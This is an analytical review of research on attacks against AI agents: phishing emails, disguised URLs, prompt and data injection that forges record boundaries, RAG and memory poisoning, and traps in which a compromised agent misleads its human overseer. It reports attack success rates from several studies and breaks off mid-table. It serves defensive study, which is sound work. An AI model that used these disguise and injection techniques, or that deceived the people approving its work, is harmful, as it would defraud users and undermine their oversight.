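# Adversarial attacks that exploit the gap between what an AI model represents and what is true

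## How a model can read an input correctly and still be wrong about the facts

A large language model computes its answers from its trained parameters and the text in its input. Companies now deploy these models as agents that can use tools to open links, answer email or make payments. An agent must decide which messages, web pages and search results to rely on, and it judges them mostly by how they read. Attackers exploit this by writing false material that reads like true material.

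When Litvak (2026) tested email agents in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, one phishing email linked to the domain linqapp.com, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described as "established". The model had no registration record or any other way to find out how old the domain was. Litvak infers that it judged the domain by whether the name sounded legitimate.

Litvak counts linqapp.com as a domain that an attacker registered. His links come from PhishTank and OpenPhish, two feeds of human-verified phishing addresses that also list malicious pages on respectable hosts such as Google Docs. If linqapp.com has an honest owner and an attacker only added a page, then "established" describes the domain accurately but is no reason to open the page. Either way, the model lacked the key fact of who controlled the page behind the link.

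### What a model's representation can contain

Here, a model's representation of an input means whatever the model treats as true or valid when it processes the text, not the numerical activations that engineers also call representations. In Litvak's test, the model's representation of the email included the sender's address and the link, which were in the input, and a claim about the domain's standing, which the model added.

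A model's representations cannot capture some facts, however good the model is. Suppose an email comes from a domain registered last Tuesday, months after the model's training ended. The sender could be a small accounting firm, or a thief who registered the domain and wrote exactly the email the firm would have written. The model's parameters and input are the same in both cases. Its answer depends only on these, and perhaps on random sampling unrelated to the domain, so it gives the same answers with the same probabilities. Longer reasoning or a better-worded instruction cannot distinguish the two cases. That requires new input, such as the registration record.

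GPT-4o-mini was bound to lack this fact, but it did not have to make a false claim. It could have reported that it did not know the domain instead of describing it with a reassuring adjective.

Litvak draws a similar conclusion from his data and calls the gap informational. He tested this directly on ten emails, which he chose because they had already got past the same three models once. Their success the second time is therefore weak evidence about how often such failures happen, though the argument from the two worlds doesn't depend on how often they do.

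The model lacks grounding, which is a link between what it asserts and evidence about the world that is independent of the text it is judging. The usual remedy is to give an agent a search tool, but this helps only if the attacker cannot also write the search results. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the Grounding Paradox, because deferring to outside sources makes a model invent less but also exposes it to whoever controls those sources.

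### One email, attacked in three ways

Suppose an AI agent handles the mail for a company's accounts department. A thief posing as a supplier emails the agent and asks for the next invoice to be paid into a new bank account.

In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker alters the surface of an input, such as a phishing email, so that the model misperceives it. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes adversarial examples as inputs with imperceptible changes that substantially shift a model's predictions. In text, the change may be a few odd characters, or a string of nonsense at the end that switches the model's classification from "phishing" to "legitimate". Researchers usually set a limit, called a budget, on how far the altered input may differ from the original, and then look for the worst case within it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness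 of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises vulnerability this way.

In a prompt injection, the model understands the text correctly but is wrong about whose instructions it contains. For example, an attacker adds a sentence to a document telling an AI assistant to forward a department's mail to an outside address, and the model treats the sentence as an order from its user. This can happen because, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, trusted instructions and outside documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between them. The added text doesn't have to be small or hidden, since the attack relies on the model's ability to follow instructions.

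In the remaining case, the attacker simply lies. The email says that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. It contains no odd characters and no request that a real supplier would not make. The model interprets the email correctly, then treats the claim as true in what it does next. Cleaning up the text would not help, but calling the supplier on the number the company already has on file would.

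The lie and the injection usually differ in whether the agent's action would be right if the message were true. Paying the new account would be correct if the supplier had changed banks, but forwarding the department's mail to a stranger would be wrong either way. A perturbation causes an earlier error by making the model misread the text. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) makes a related distinction between adversarial passages with meaningless prefixes or suffixes and passages that carry meaning, though a meaningful passage may still be an order rather than a lie. To isolate deception, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) exclude instruction overrides and fake system directives from their test emails in *AgentPhishing*.

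Real attacks often combine these errors. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example. An email tool gives the agent a structured record, with a sender field that the mail service fills in and a body that the sender writes. The attacker puts text in the body that imitates the boundaries between records. Ordinary software still parses the record as one email, but the model reads it as two, the second apparently from someone the user trusts.

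Choi and colleagues set this beside instruction injection in a simple notation. Write I for the instructions, T for trusted data such as the sender field, U for untrusted data such as the body, and A for whatever the attacker adds to U. When an instruction injection succeeds, the model behaves almost as if A had stood among the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

When a data injection succeeds, it behaves almost as if A had stood among the trusted data:

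LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In a data injection attack, the agent misreads the structure of its input and so forms a false belief about who wrote what. It then continues its user's task using the attacker's data. Choi and colleagues found that, against state-of-the-art agent defences, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injection reached 50.0% in the worst case. Data injection can get past these defences because they separate instructions from data, and they treat a forged sender as data.

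Attacks that deceive a model can also give it instructions. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which small perturbations of images and sound recordings carried written instructions, so the model received an order by misperceiving its input. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) groups together four kinds of entry planted in an agent's memory: malicious rules, forged authorisations, false facts and instructions that wait for a trigger. A forged authorisation falsely states that the user gave permission, and it has the force of a command.

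### Why a signal loses its value

If the model cannot have the fact, it has to go by signals. A signal is a feature of an input that a model treats as evidence that the input is valid: a professional tone, say, or a sender's address that matches the link. How much a signal is worth follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds of validity = prior odds × P(signal | valid) / P(signal | malicious)

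The prior odds are the ratio of valid to malicious inputs before anyone looks at the signal. The likelihood ratio, which multiplies them, is the share of valid inputs that show the signal divided by the share of malicious inputs that do.

Litvak's collection holds 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails, so the prior odds that an email is legitimate are 1. The sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails and in 73 of the phishing emails. The likelihood ratio is 0.984 / 0.073, or about 13.5. Matching domains are therefore a good signal, since an email that has them is legitimate with a probability of about 93%.

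The likelihood ratio falls as attackers learn to imitate the signal. If a quarter of phishing emails had matching domains, the ratio would be 3.9. At half it would be 2.0, and if all of them matched it would be 0.98, making a match almost useless as evidence. In general, as P(signal | malicious) rises towards 1, the ratio falls towards P(signal | valid). If nearly every valid input carries the signal, the ratio ends close to 1 and the posterior odds return almost to the prior odds. If fewer valid inputs carry it, the ratio ends lower. Matching domains may be less common in valid email than Litvak's 98.4%, because honest people often send links to shared documents or meeting tools on other domains, and he warns that his figure does not represent email at large. If the true figure were 60%, the ratio would start at 8.2 and end at 0.6, at which point a match would count slightly against the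 sender.

The formula applies even if a language model never carries out the calculation. It gives the most that a perfect reasoner could extract from the signal, so a model cannot exceed that limit by reasoning better about the same signal. In training, a model learns roughly the ratio that held in its training data, and the attacker then changes the denominator. Litvak calls the deliberate version of this change signal inversion, in which the adversary finds the feature that the model relies on and supplies it.

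Checking more signals helps less when the same attackers fake all of them. Take three signals that every valid email shows and that 20% of malicious emails show. If attackers fake them independently, all three together have a likelihood ratio of 125 in favor of the email being valid. If the same 20% of malicious emails show all three, the ratio is only 5, the same as for one signal alone. An attacker who writes a convincing email will usually supply the tone, the context and the matching address together.

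A signal stays useful when it is difficult or expensive to fake. By Litvak's figure, a domain costs about ten dollars a year, or one cent per email if the attacker sends a thousand. An attacker will pay for a signal as long as the extra successes are worth more than it costs, and here almost any success covers it. A domain's age is harder to fake, because nobody can register a domain today and give it ten years of history, though an attacker can buy an old one. An entry in the company's own list of suppliers is harder still, since the attacker would have to break in to create it. The signal must also be much harder or more expensive for attackers to produce than for honest senders. Otherwise honest senders will drop it too, and it will become rarer in real messages as well as forged ones. Most signals that stay useful are in records outside the message that the sender does not control, and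 comparing an input with such a record is an external check.

### The AI Agent Traps taxonomy

*AI Agent Traps* gives the most extensive classification of these attacks so far. It sorts them into six classes by the part of an agent's working cycle that the attacker targets. The classes don't show whether the planted material is false, so the last column below adds that to the original scheme.

| Class | Target | Method | Role of false facts |
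|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands in page code, metadata or media files that people do not see | Usually small: the hidden text gives orders |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants wording and context, mostly without overt commands | Varies: the slant may consist of true statements |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants statements in document collections, corrupts stored memories or worked examples | Central where the planted statements are fabricated |
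| Behavioural control | Action | Gives explicit commands to drop safeguards, leak data or start sub-agents | Usually small |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sends signals that set off damaging behaviour across many agents | Central in fabricated reports and invented identities |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses a compromised agent to mislead the person who approves its work | The falsehood reaches a person through the agent |

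The clearest case of factual deception is a cognitive state trap that Franklin and colleagues call RAG knowledge poisoning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. An attacker who gets a fabricated statement into the document collection can make the agent treat it as verified fact. Two of the systemic traps work the same way on a larger scale. In an interdependence cascade, a single fabricated financial report could start a chain of automated sales. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many fake identities that falsely appear to be independent of one another.

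Semantic manipulation is an awkward category because it includes attacks both with and without false statements. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*, a column by an executive at a security vendor, gives the example of an agent choosing a supplier from search results that repeatedly call one firm the gold standard. Those results need not contain a checkable lie. The category also includes attempts to get a phishing message past a safety filter by presenting it as a security audit simulation, which combine an instruction with a false statement about the situation.

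Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap and that some have been studied much less than others. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper describes one systemic trap as currently more hypothetical. That trap splits a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them over several sources.

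### Recall, false positives and attack success

Experiments on these attacks mainly report three rates, including recall and the false positive rate. Suppose a detector receives 50 malicious emails and 950 legitimate ones, and blocks 45 of the malicious emails and 19 of the legitimate ones. Its recall, the share of malicious items it catches, is 45/50, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate items it wrongly blocks, is 19/950, or 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that blocks everything has a recall of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

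The detector's verdict is also a signal, so the odds formula applies to it. The odds that an email is malicious start at 50 to 950. A block multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45, making them 45 to 19. About 30% of blocked emails are therefore legitimate, even though the false positive rate is only 2%.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose a detector misses five of 50 malicious emails, and an agent that receives those five follows the instructions in three. The detector's miss rate is 10%, but the attack success rate is 6%. Tan and colleagues therefore measure detection and compliance separately.

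Papers also use different denominators. Zhan and colleagues report a drift rate, which counts confident wrong verdicts and excludes questions on which the agent abstained. An agent that faces 50 questions with poisoned sources, abstains on 20, gets 15 right and gives the attacker's answer to 15 has a drift rate of 50% (15 of 30) and an attack success rate of 30% (15 of 50).

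## Web addresses disguised as trustworthy

An agent often has to decide whether to open a link before it can see the page, so it judges the link by its address. Only one part of a web address shows who controls the page. An attacker who owns that part can fill the rest with almost any words, so a model that relies on those words to judge the page is trusting the attacker's description.

### Which part of an address decides where the browser goes

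Suppose a parcel company owns the domain northpost.example and puts its tracking page at the address below. (Internet standards reserve the ending .example for illustrations, so none of these addresses leads anywhere.)

`https://www.northpost.example/track?parcel=4417`

The browser contacts the server listed for the host name, which runs from the double slash to the next slash. Reading a host name from the right shows who controls it. The last piece, .example, is the top-level domain, like .com or .org. The company registered the name northpost under it, and together they form the registered domain. Under endings such as .co.uk, the registered domain has three pieces. The www in front is a subdomain, and a domain's owner can create any number of subdomains without registering them. The path, /track, follows the host name and identifies a page on the server. The parameters follow the question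 mark and pass on details such as a parcel number.

Now suppose a thief registers k7page.example. The thief can't put a page on northpost.example without breaking in, but can write any of these:

| Where the thief puts the words | Resulting address |
|---|---|
| Subdomain | `official-parcel-tracking.k7page.example` |
| Subdomain, copying the real address | `www.northpost.example.k7page.example` |
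| Path | `k7page.example/official/parcel/tracking` |
| Parameter | `k7page.example/?this-is-the-official-tracking-page` |

All four lead to the thief's server. The parameter takes the least work, because most sites ignore parameters they don't recognise and the thief has nothing to set up.

Older tricks change the registered domain, so the attacker has to register the altered name. A misspelt domain may add a letter (northposst.example), swap one (northpist.example) or repeat the whole name. In a homograph attack, the attacker replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic о in place of the Latin o. Computers store the two letters under different codes, so a language model could in principle detect a substitution that its user would miss.

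### Fraudulent links in teams of agents

In *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Dezhang Kong of Zhejiang University and seven co-authors tested eleven kinds of link on groups of cooperating agents. In the simplest setup, a travel assistant under the attacker's control recommends a link and an auditor agent rates its risk. The attack fails if the auditor answers "high risk". The researchers tested each kind of link ten times with no defence and ten times with each of three defensive prompts from earlier studies.

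The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on AutoGen, a software framework for running several agents together.

| Kind of link | Success, no defence | Average over all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain unfamiliar domain | 80% | 77.5% |
| Misspelt brand, extra letter | 90% | 92.5% |
| Misspelt brand, swapped letter | 80% | 85% |
| Brand name repeated | 90% | 80% |
| Look-alike letter | 40% | 60% |
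| Numeric address with no name | 40% | 55% |
| Reassuring words in subdomain | 50% | 75% |
| Reassuring words in parameter | 60% | 60% |
| Reassuring words in path | 20% | 52.5% |
| Real brand's address in subdomain | 0% | 17.5% |
| Real brand's address in path | 10% | 72.5% |

The plain domain has no disguise, so it serves as a baseline. With no defence, every link with words or a brand in its subdomain, path or parameter succeeded less often than the plain one. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of 80% from 60%, but enough to distinguish 80% from 0% or 10%. In this test, the model's tendency to accept an unknown domain mattered more than the disguise.

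That pattern did not hold when the researchers moved the same model and arrangement to other frameworks. On CAMEL, with no defence, the plain domain never succeeded, while addresses with reassuring words in the path or parameter succeeded all ten times. On MetaGPT, the plain domain succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini therefore accepted an unfamiliar domain in zero, eight or ten of ten attempts, depending on the framework, because nothing in the address itself could show whether it was trustworthy.

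Two of the three defensive prompts made attacks on AutoGen more successful. The average success rate was 50.9% with no defence and 47.2% with the first prompt, but 82.7% and 83.6% with the other two. With DeepSeek-Reasoner, in a different arrangement on MetaGPT, the third prompt instead cut the rate from 48.2% to 28.2%. Developers can't assume that a warning that helps one model will help another.

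The researchers also compared ways of organising the agents, using GPT-4o-mini on MetaGPT. Deceptive links succeeded in 93.6% of attempts when a second agent reviewed the recommendation before the audit, and in 59.1% when agents debated it. But only the debating agents also had a safe link to choose, which may explain part of the gap. A revised version of the paper ranks the arrangements differently, with debate the least resistant and voting the most resistant, according to the AI-testing company Promptfoo's summary, *MAS Link Deception*.

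Every attempt failed when the assistant's message recommended a "secure website", and every attempt succeeded when the word "secure" was left out. The researchers guess that security vocabulary prompts the model to check for danger. If so, a reassuring word can also act as a warning, and an attacker who notices this will omit it.

To explain why filters miss these links, the paper defines a "malicious content concentration":

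M = ω·M_E + θ·M_D

M_E measures the openly harmful meaning in the part that does the damage, which for a link is the registered domain. M_D measures the openly harmful meaning in the persuasive words around that part, and ω and θ are weights. M_E is high for a request for bomb-making instructions, where the harm is in the text, but near zero for a link, because the harm is on the linked page. The researchers estimate none of these quantities, so the formula restates their argument and is not evidence for it. The argument is still sound, because a filter that looks for harmful content will find little in an address.

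### The MalURLBench test

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *MalURLBench*, a larger test of a single agent's decision, from 61,845 disguised addresses. They took real malicious sites from public blocklists and sorted them into seven kinds: phishing, malware, fraud, hacked sites, information theft, remote control and malicious advertising. They then wrote templates that put misleading words in the subdomain, path or parameters and left the registered domain unchanged. They had GPT-4o expand these templates, telling it to avoid "secure" and related words, and kept 15 for each of ten scenarios: parcel tracking, customer service, shopping, food delivery, weather, job search, music, short videos, news and concerts.

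Each of the 12 models classified a sample of 3,150 addresses, made by putting 21 sites into all 150 templates, five times. The model received a short message containing the link and had to answer "No Risk", "Medium Risk" or "High Risk". The instructions were to apply a personality model and a police interrogation technique. Seven of the ten messages also called the link official or trusted, so some of the reassurance came from the message rather than the address.

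The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model accepted the link in its written response. They do not specify how they counted "Medium Risk" responses, which could change every success rate. No model opened a page in the main test. In a separate check, a browsing agent running Qwen-Plus opened three disguised addresses, which the researchers chose because the sites contained only advertisements.

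If a model accepted fewer than 10% of the links in a scenario, the researchers reworked the templates. They used one copy of DeepSeek-Coder to diagnose why the attack had failed and another to write new variants, for up to ten rounds. The table shows each model's published rates, averaged over the ten scenarios, before and after this step.

| Model | Original templates | After rework |
|---|---|---|
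| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% | no rework |
| DeepSeek-Chat (V3.1) | 84.5% | no rework |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5% | no rework |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.9% | no rework |
| Mistral-Small | 98.2% | no rework |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 99.9% | no rework |

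The headline range of 32.9% to 99.9% therefore combines results from two kinds of attack. The 32.9% is for GPT-3.5-Turbo, attacked with templates that the researchers had improved against it, and the 99.9% is for Mixtral, attacked with the original templates. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the table is a poor guide to models released in 2026.

The main test also can't show how much the disguises helped, because it includes no plain versions of the same addresses. Kong and colleagues made that comparison on a very small scale. They gave Llama-3-8B two messages with plain malicious addresses and two with disguised ones, 20 times each. The model accepted the plain addresses in 15% and 20% of attempts and the disguised ones in 60% and 75%. The difference is large, but it comes from only four messages. Repeating each message shows how much the model's answers vary, but little about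 how it would treat other addresses.

The main test has no legitimate addresses either. Mixtral may accept every link, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the oldest models in the table, may do well because it tends to reject links in general.

### What made a model more likely to accept a link

The choice of model mattered most, but it is unclear why. Kong and colleagues report that, among the six models whose sizes they could establish, larger ones accepted fewer links. But two models with seven billion parameters scored 51.1% and 94.9%. The trend also depends on DeepSeek-Coder, which they list at 671 billion parameters, the same figure they give for the whole of DeepSeek-Chat.

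They also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, are more vulnerable than dense models, which use all of it. Their comparison includes two mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral and DeepSeek-Chat, and leaves Llama-2-7B out of the dense group. The contrast is much weaker when Llama-2-7B's 94.9% is included.

Sentences such as "this is a popular food delivery service" succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, while imitations of well-known addresses succeeded in 60.9%. The researchers think models have seen the real addresses often enough in training to recognize the copies as unusual. Copied brand addresses in the subdomain very rarely succeeded on AutoGen, which fits this explanation.

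Weather had the highest acceptance rate of the ten scenarios, at 82.9%. Parcel tracking and food delivery were below 60%, and the researchers suggest that models are more careful with money or personal details. But news, which involves neither, also averaged only about 58% in the published results. Each scenario also had its own message and templates, so the test can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the wording.

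Links with subdomains of up to 20 characters succeeded more often than links with longer ones. Beyond 20 characters, subdomain length made no consistent difference, and the length of the path or parameters had no effect. This may reflect the models' training data, since ordinary addresses often have long paths and parameters but rarely long subdomains.

The finding on top-level domains is harder to interpret. Addresses ending in .link, .art and .dev had higher success rates than those ending in .com or .net. The researchers argue the opposite, that models trust the familiar endings more and that attackers could gain by using them. With only 21 sites spread over at least eight endings, the effect could also come from a few individual domain names.

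### URLGuard, a filter trained on 280 addresses

Kong and colleagues built a filter called URLGuard that checks an address before the agent acts on it. They started from Llama-2-7B, one of the most easily fooled models in their test, and fine-tuned it on 140 disguised addresses and 140 normal ones, each with a written reason for its label. All the disguised addresses came from templates for the shopping scenario, so they tested the filter on the other nine scenarios.

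They used a method called QLoRA, which compresses the original model, freezes it and trains only small additions to some of its weight matrices. If W is one of those matrices, the tuned model uses

W + (α/r)·BA

where A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank r, here 16, limits how complicated the change can be, and the scaling factor α was 32, so the model adds 2BA to W.

Across the nine scenarios, average attack success fell from 97.8% to 16.8%. URLGuard accepted at most 14% of the malicious links in seven of them, and almost none in four of those seven. It did much worse in the other two, accepting 61% in music and 70% in weather. The researchers attribute this to the small training set.

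The reported test did not measure false positives because it contained only malicious addresses, although the training set also included normal ones. Where malicious addresses are rare, URLGuard could block more normal addresses than malicious ones even with a low false positive rate.

### Whether the models lack knowledge

Kong and colleagues conclude that models fail because they know too little about malicious addresses. Web pages often link to their own images and subpages with shortened addresses, so complete addresses may be rare in training data, and deliberately deceptive ones even rarer. The researchers believe the large improvement from 280 examples confirms their conclusion.

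The claim covers two kinds of knowledge. One is how an address works, including which part is the registered domain. Models may already have this knowledge but fail to apply it. So few examples could hardly teach a model the subject from nothing, but they could teach it to use knowledge it already had. The researchers do not report testing this, which they could do simply by asking the original Llama-2-7B to name the registered domain in each address. If it answered correctly but still accepted the link, lack of knowledge would not be the explanation.

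URLGuard may instead have learned to recognise a style. The test addresses used the same three positions and similar phrases to the training addresses, so a filter could score well by rejecting any address that contains a run of English words. It would then also reject many news articles and blog posts, whose paths often contain their headlines. The uneven results also suggest that URLGuard didn't learn the rule for finding a registered domain. It blocked nearly every bad link about parcels but accepted most of those about weather, even though the rule is the same for both.

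The researchers also rewrote the disguises as ordinary sentences and compared Llama-2-7B's internal activations for the two versions. The versions formed separate groups when plotted in two dimensions, which the researchers offered as further evidence that addresses are a special case. But texts that look so different would probably produce different activations anyway, so the plot doesn't show that the model reasons differently about addresses.

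The other kind of knowledge is who controls a particular domain. Training can't supply this for a domain registered afterwards, as in the earlier example of the accounting firm and the thief. Training can teach a model the names of known malicious sites, but this works like a blocklist that is no longer updated once training ends. If the thief drops the reassuring words and just sends k7page.example, URLGuard has no disguise to detect. The filter could reject every domain it doesn't know, but then it would also block the sites of new businesses.

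Solving the structural part of the problem doesn't require a language model. Promptfoo recommends ordinary software that extracts the registered domain and compares it with an approved list before any agent sees the link. This software would reject all four of the thief's addresses in the parcel example, however persuasive their wording, because their registered domain, k7page.example, is not on the list. It would reject a look-alike of northpost.example for the same reason. If a domain is on no list, someone has to look up who registered it and when.

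## Phishing emails whose sender and link domains match

An email agent that can't look up who registered a link's domain can still compare that domain with the one in the sender's address. In ordinary phishing the two usually differ, because the attacker writes from a free email account and links to a site on another domain. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both. Litvak calls this infrastructure phishing. He measured its effect in PhishNChips, the March 2026 study in which GPT-4o-mini called linqapp.com "established".

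### The emails and the models

Litvak's 1,000 phishing emails combine real malicious links with text written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In 73 of them, the sender's domain matches the link's domain. These 73 are about plausible business matters, such as vendor contracts and client proposals, and Litvak kept urgent language and bad grammar out of them. His 1,000 legitimate emails are also synthetic.

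Litvak defends synthetic mail on the grounds that real attackers now use the same models, that phishing links expire within hours, and that nobody can balance a real collection by category. Older collections also have problems, as Conti, Banzer and Apruzzese (2025) argue that most earlier research on phishing detection used unrepresentative emails. But Litvak's check on realism is weak. He reports that 987 of the legitimate emails were approved by at least six of the 11 models under at least one of six prompts. Some of those prompts led models to approve most of the emails, and a model's approval doesn't show that people write such emails.

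The 11 models are mostly fast, cheap ones from late 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Litvak left out slower reasoning models because of their cost and delay, so the study can't show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

Every model judged every email under ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 judgements. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's material. The model received the email's sender, subject, body and link. Without opening the link, it answered 1 to proceed with the link or 0 to leave it alone.

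### How much the system prompt changed the results

Six of the ten prompts set a general attitude. The table gives averages over all 11 models.

| Attitude in the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first: err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced: separate safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Trusting: colleagues routinely share documents | 37% | 32% |
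| Helpful: avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% |
| Baseline: decide whether the user should click | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first: don't waste time on verification | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini's results varied most. It let through less than 1% of phishing under the security-first prompt and 97% under another, mostly because the prompts changed how readily it blocked any email. Under the security-first prompt, it also blocked about 83% of legitimate mail. Its averages imply that under the other five prompts it blocked only about 20% of phishing and less than 2% of legitimate mail.

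The same is true of the averages, though to a lesser degree. Recall divided by the false positive rate ranges from 1.6 for the security-first prompt to 2.5 for the baseline, so a block was not strong evidence of phishing under any of the six attitudes.

The wording of the prompt did not have predictable effects either. In the helpful prompt, Litvak told models to avoid blocking legitimate requests, but they blocked 36% of the legitimate emails, more than under any other prompt except the security-first one. Models did worse with the efficiency-first prompt than with the baseline on both measures.

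Litvak attributes these differences to the system prompt, but he also changed the user message containing each email. In the trusting condition, for example, the message said the user's boss was waiting for something important. He also tested the effects of the two separately on two Gemini models. A security-minded system prompt raised recall by 32.0 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash and 37.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.9 and 10.6 points for a security-minded user message.

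On Gemini 3 Flash, the security-minded message raised recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt was neutral and lowered it by 12.8 points when the system prompt already urged caution. These two effects average to a gain of 0.9 points.

### A rule that almost matches ordinary software

Litvak then replaced the general prompts with a specific rule. He told the models that a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's domain is the most reliable sign of phishing and should be the main basis for their decision. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average recall of the 11 models under the general prompts, at 32.8%. With the rule, its recall rose to 93.7%, with a false positive rate of 3.8%.

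The make-up of the collection explains why. Taking the other 927 phishing emails as mismatched, the counts are:

| | Legitimate | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Domains match | 984 | 73 |
| Domains differ | 16 | 927 |

As calculated earlier, a match multiplies the odds that an email is legitimate by about 13.5. A mismatch is stronger evidence of phishing, multiplying those odds by 0.927/0.016, or about 58. Ordinary software that blocked every mismatch and nothing else would have a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. On this collection, GPT-4o-mini added very little to that comparison, with recall one point higher and a false positive rate about two points higher.

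These figures hold only while few attackers match their sender and link domains. If all 1,000 phishing emails had matching domains, the ratio for a match would drop to about 1, and the software would catch no phishing but still block the 16 legitimate emails.

The rule also leads models to block legitimate emails that link to other domains. Litvak generated 100 more legitimate emails whose sender and link domains differed. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. On the main collection, their false positive rates under the same rule were 3.8% and 1.1%.

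His even split between phishing and legitimate mail further exaggerates how well the rule works. If 1% of incoming mail were phishing and the other rates stayed the same, about 93 phishing and 158 legitimate emails out of 10,000 would have mismatched domains, so most emails with mismatched domains would be legitimate.

Litvak also argues that the rule harmed models that were already good detectors, because it made them rely too narrowly on one signal. Claude Haiku's recall fell from an average of 94.6% under the general prompts to 75.4%, which he describes as a net loss. But his figures imply that Haiku's false positive rate, the share of legitimate emails it flagged as phishing, fell from 81.2% to about 2.6%. On his own summary measure, recall minus false positive rate, Haiku improved from 13 points to 73.

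### When the attacker matches the domains

Litvak compared recall on the mismatched phishing emails with recall on the 73 matching ones. He tested the plain matching rule, a version that warned models not to trust an email's content, and a strict version that told them to block an email whenever they had any doubt.

| System prompt | Recall, domains differ | Recall, domains match |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 84.6% | 43.1% |
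| Matching rule, distrust content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Matching rule, block if in doubt | 98.6% | 87.9% |
| Baseline | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |

Under the plain rule, GPT-4o-mini's recall was 98.7% on phishing emails whose sender and link domains differed, but 30.1% on those whose domains matched. Its overall recall was still 93.7% because only 7.3% of the phishing emails had matching domains. If half of them had, the same two rates would give an overall recall of about 64%.

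Phishing emails whose sender and link domains match are an example of signal inversion. Litvak argues that the more useful a signal is, the greater the danger, because a feature that separates phishing from legitimate mail well also gives attackers a clear target.

The baseline prompt, which contains nothing about domains, produced better results on the matching emails than on the others. Litvak concludes that models can detect infrastructure phishing unless told to trust a match. But the 73 matching emails also differ from the rest in subject matter and style, so the rise from 54.9% to 81.2% has several possible causes.

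Comparing two prompts on the same 73 emails avoids that problem. Models caught 38 percentage points more of them with the baseline prompt than with the matching rule. Part of this gap arises because models blocked email more readily under the baseline. They blocked 23% of legitimate mail under the baseline and 7.4% of legitimate emails with matching domains under the rule. The rule made models less likely to block both legitimate and phishing emails with matching domains, and recall alone can't show whether it also made them worse at distinguishing the two.

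### What the models wrote when they accepted phishing

The models' written answers give more direct evidence that the rule misled them. Under the matching rule, they accepted the infrastructure phishing emails 457 times. In 281 of those cases, the answer was longer than 50 characters and included some reasoning. Litvak searched these 281 answers by keyword and reports that 98% cited consistent domains as evidence that the email was legitimate.

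That figure is probably too high, because Litvak's keywords included "no red flags", which needn't refer to domains. The most common single pattern, an explicit mention of consistent domains, appeared in 65% of the answers. The other 176 answers were too short to show any reasoning, and a written explanation may leave out part of what led to a decision. Even so, a model that accepts an email and explains that the domains match is following Litvak's instructions.

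In about a tenth of the longer answers, the model flagged a problem but accepted the email anyway. Grok described the path of one link as unusual because it included the name of the bank Chase, but added that this did not outweigh the matching domains. Litvak had told the models to rely "primarily" on comparing the domains. He thinks a human analyst would have understood that other evidence still counted, but he did not test any.

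Detection rates also varied with the business story in the email. Under the rule, models caught 51.3% of matching emails that offered a quick file share, 35.5% of those about vendor contracts and 28.7% of those about client proposals.

### Which models resisted

The table shows each model's recall under the matching rule, and then its results under a repaired version of the rule. Because only 73 emails match, each model's recall on them is uncertain by 10 to 12 points either way.

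| Model | Rule: domains differ | Rule: domains match | Repaired: domains match | Repaired: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 97.1% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 98.6% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1% | 65.8% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 63.0% | 95.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 47.9% | 98.6% | 36.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78.7% | 35.6% | 94.5% | 51.1% |
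| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 30.1% | 76.7% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.3% | 19.2% | 84.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4% | 19.2% | 65.8% | 7.4% |
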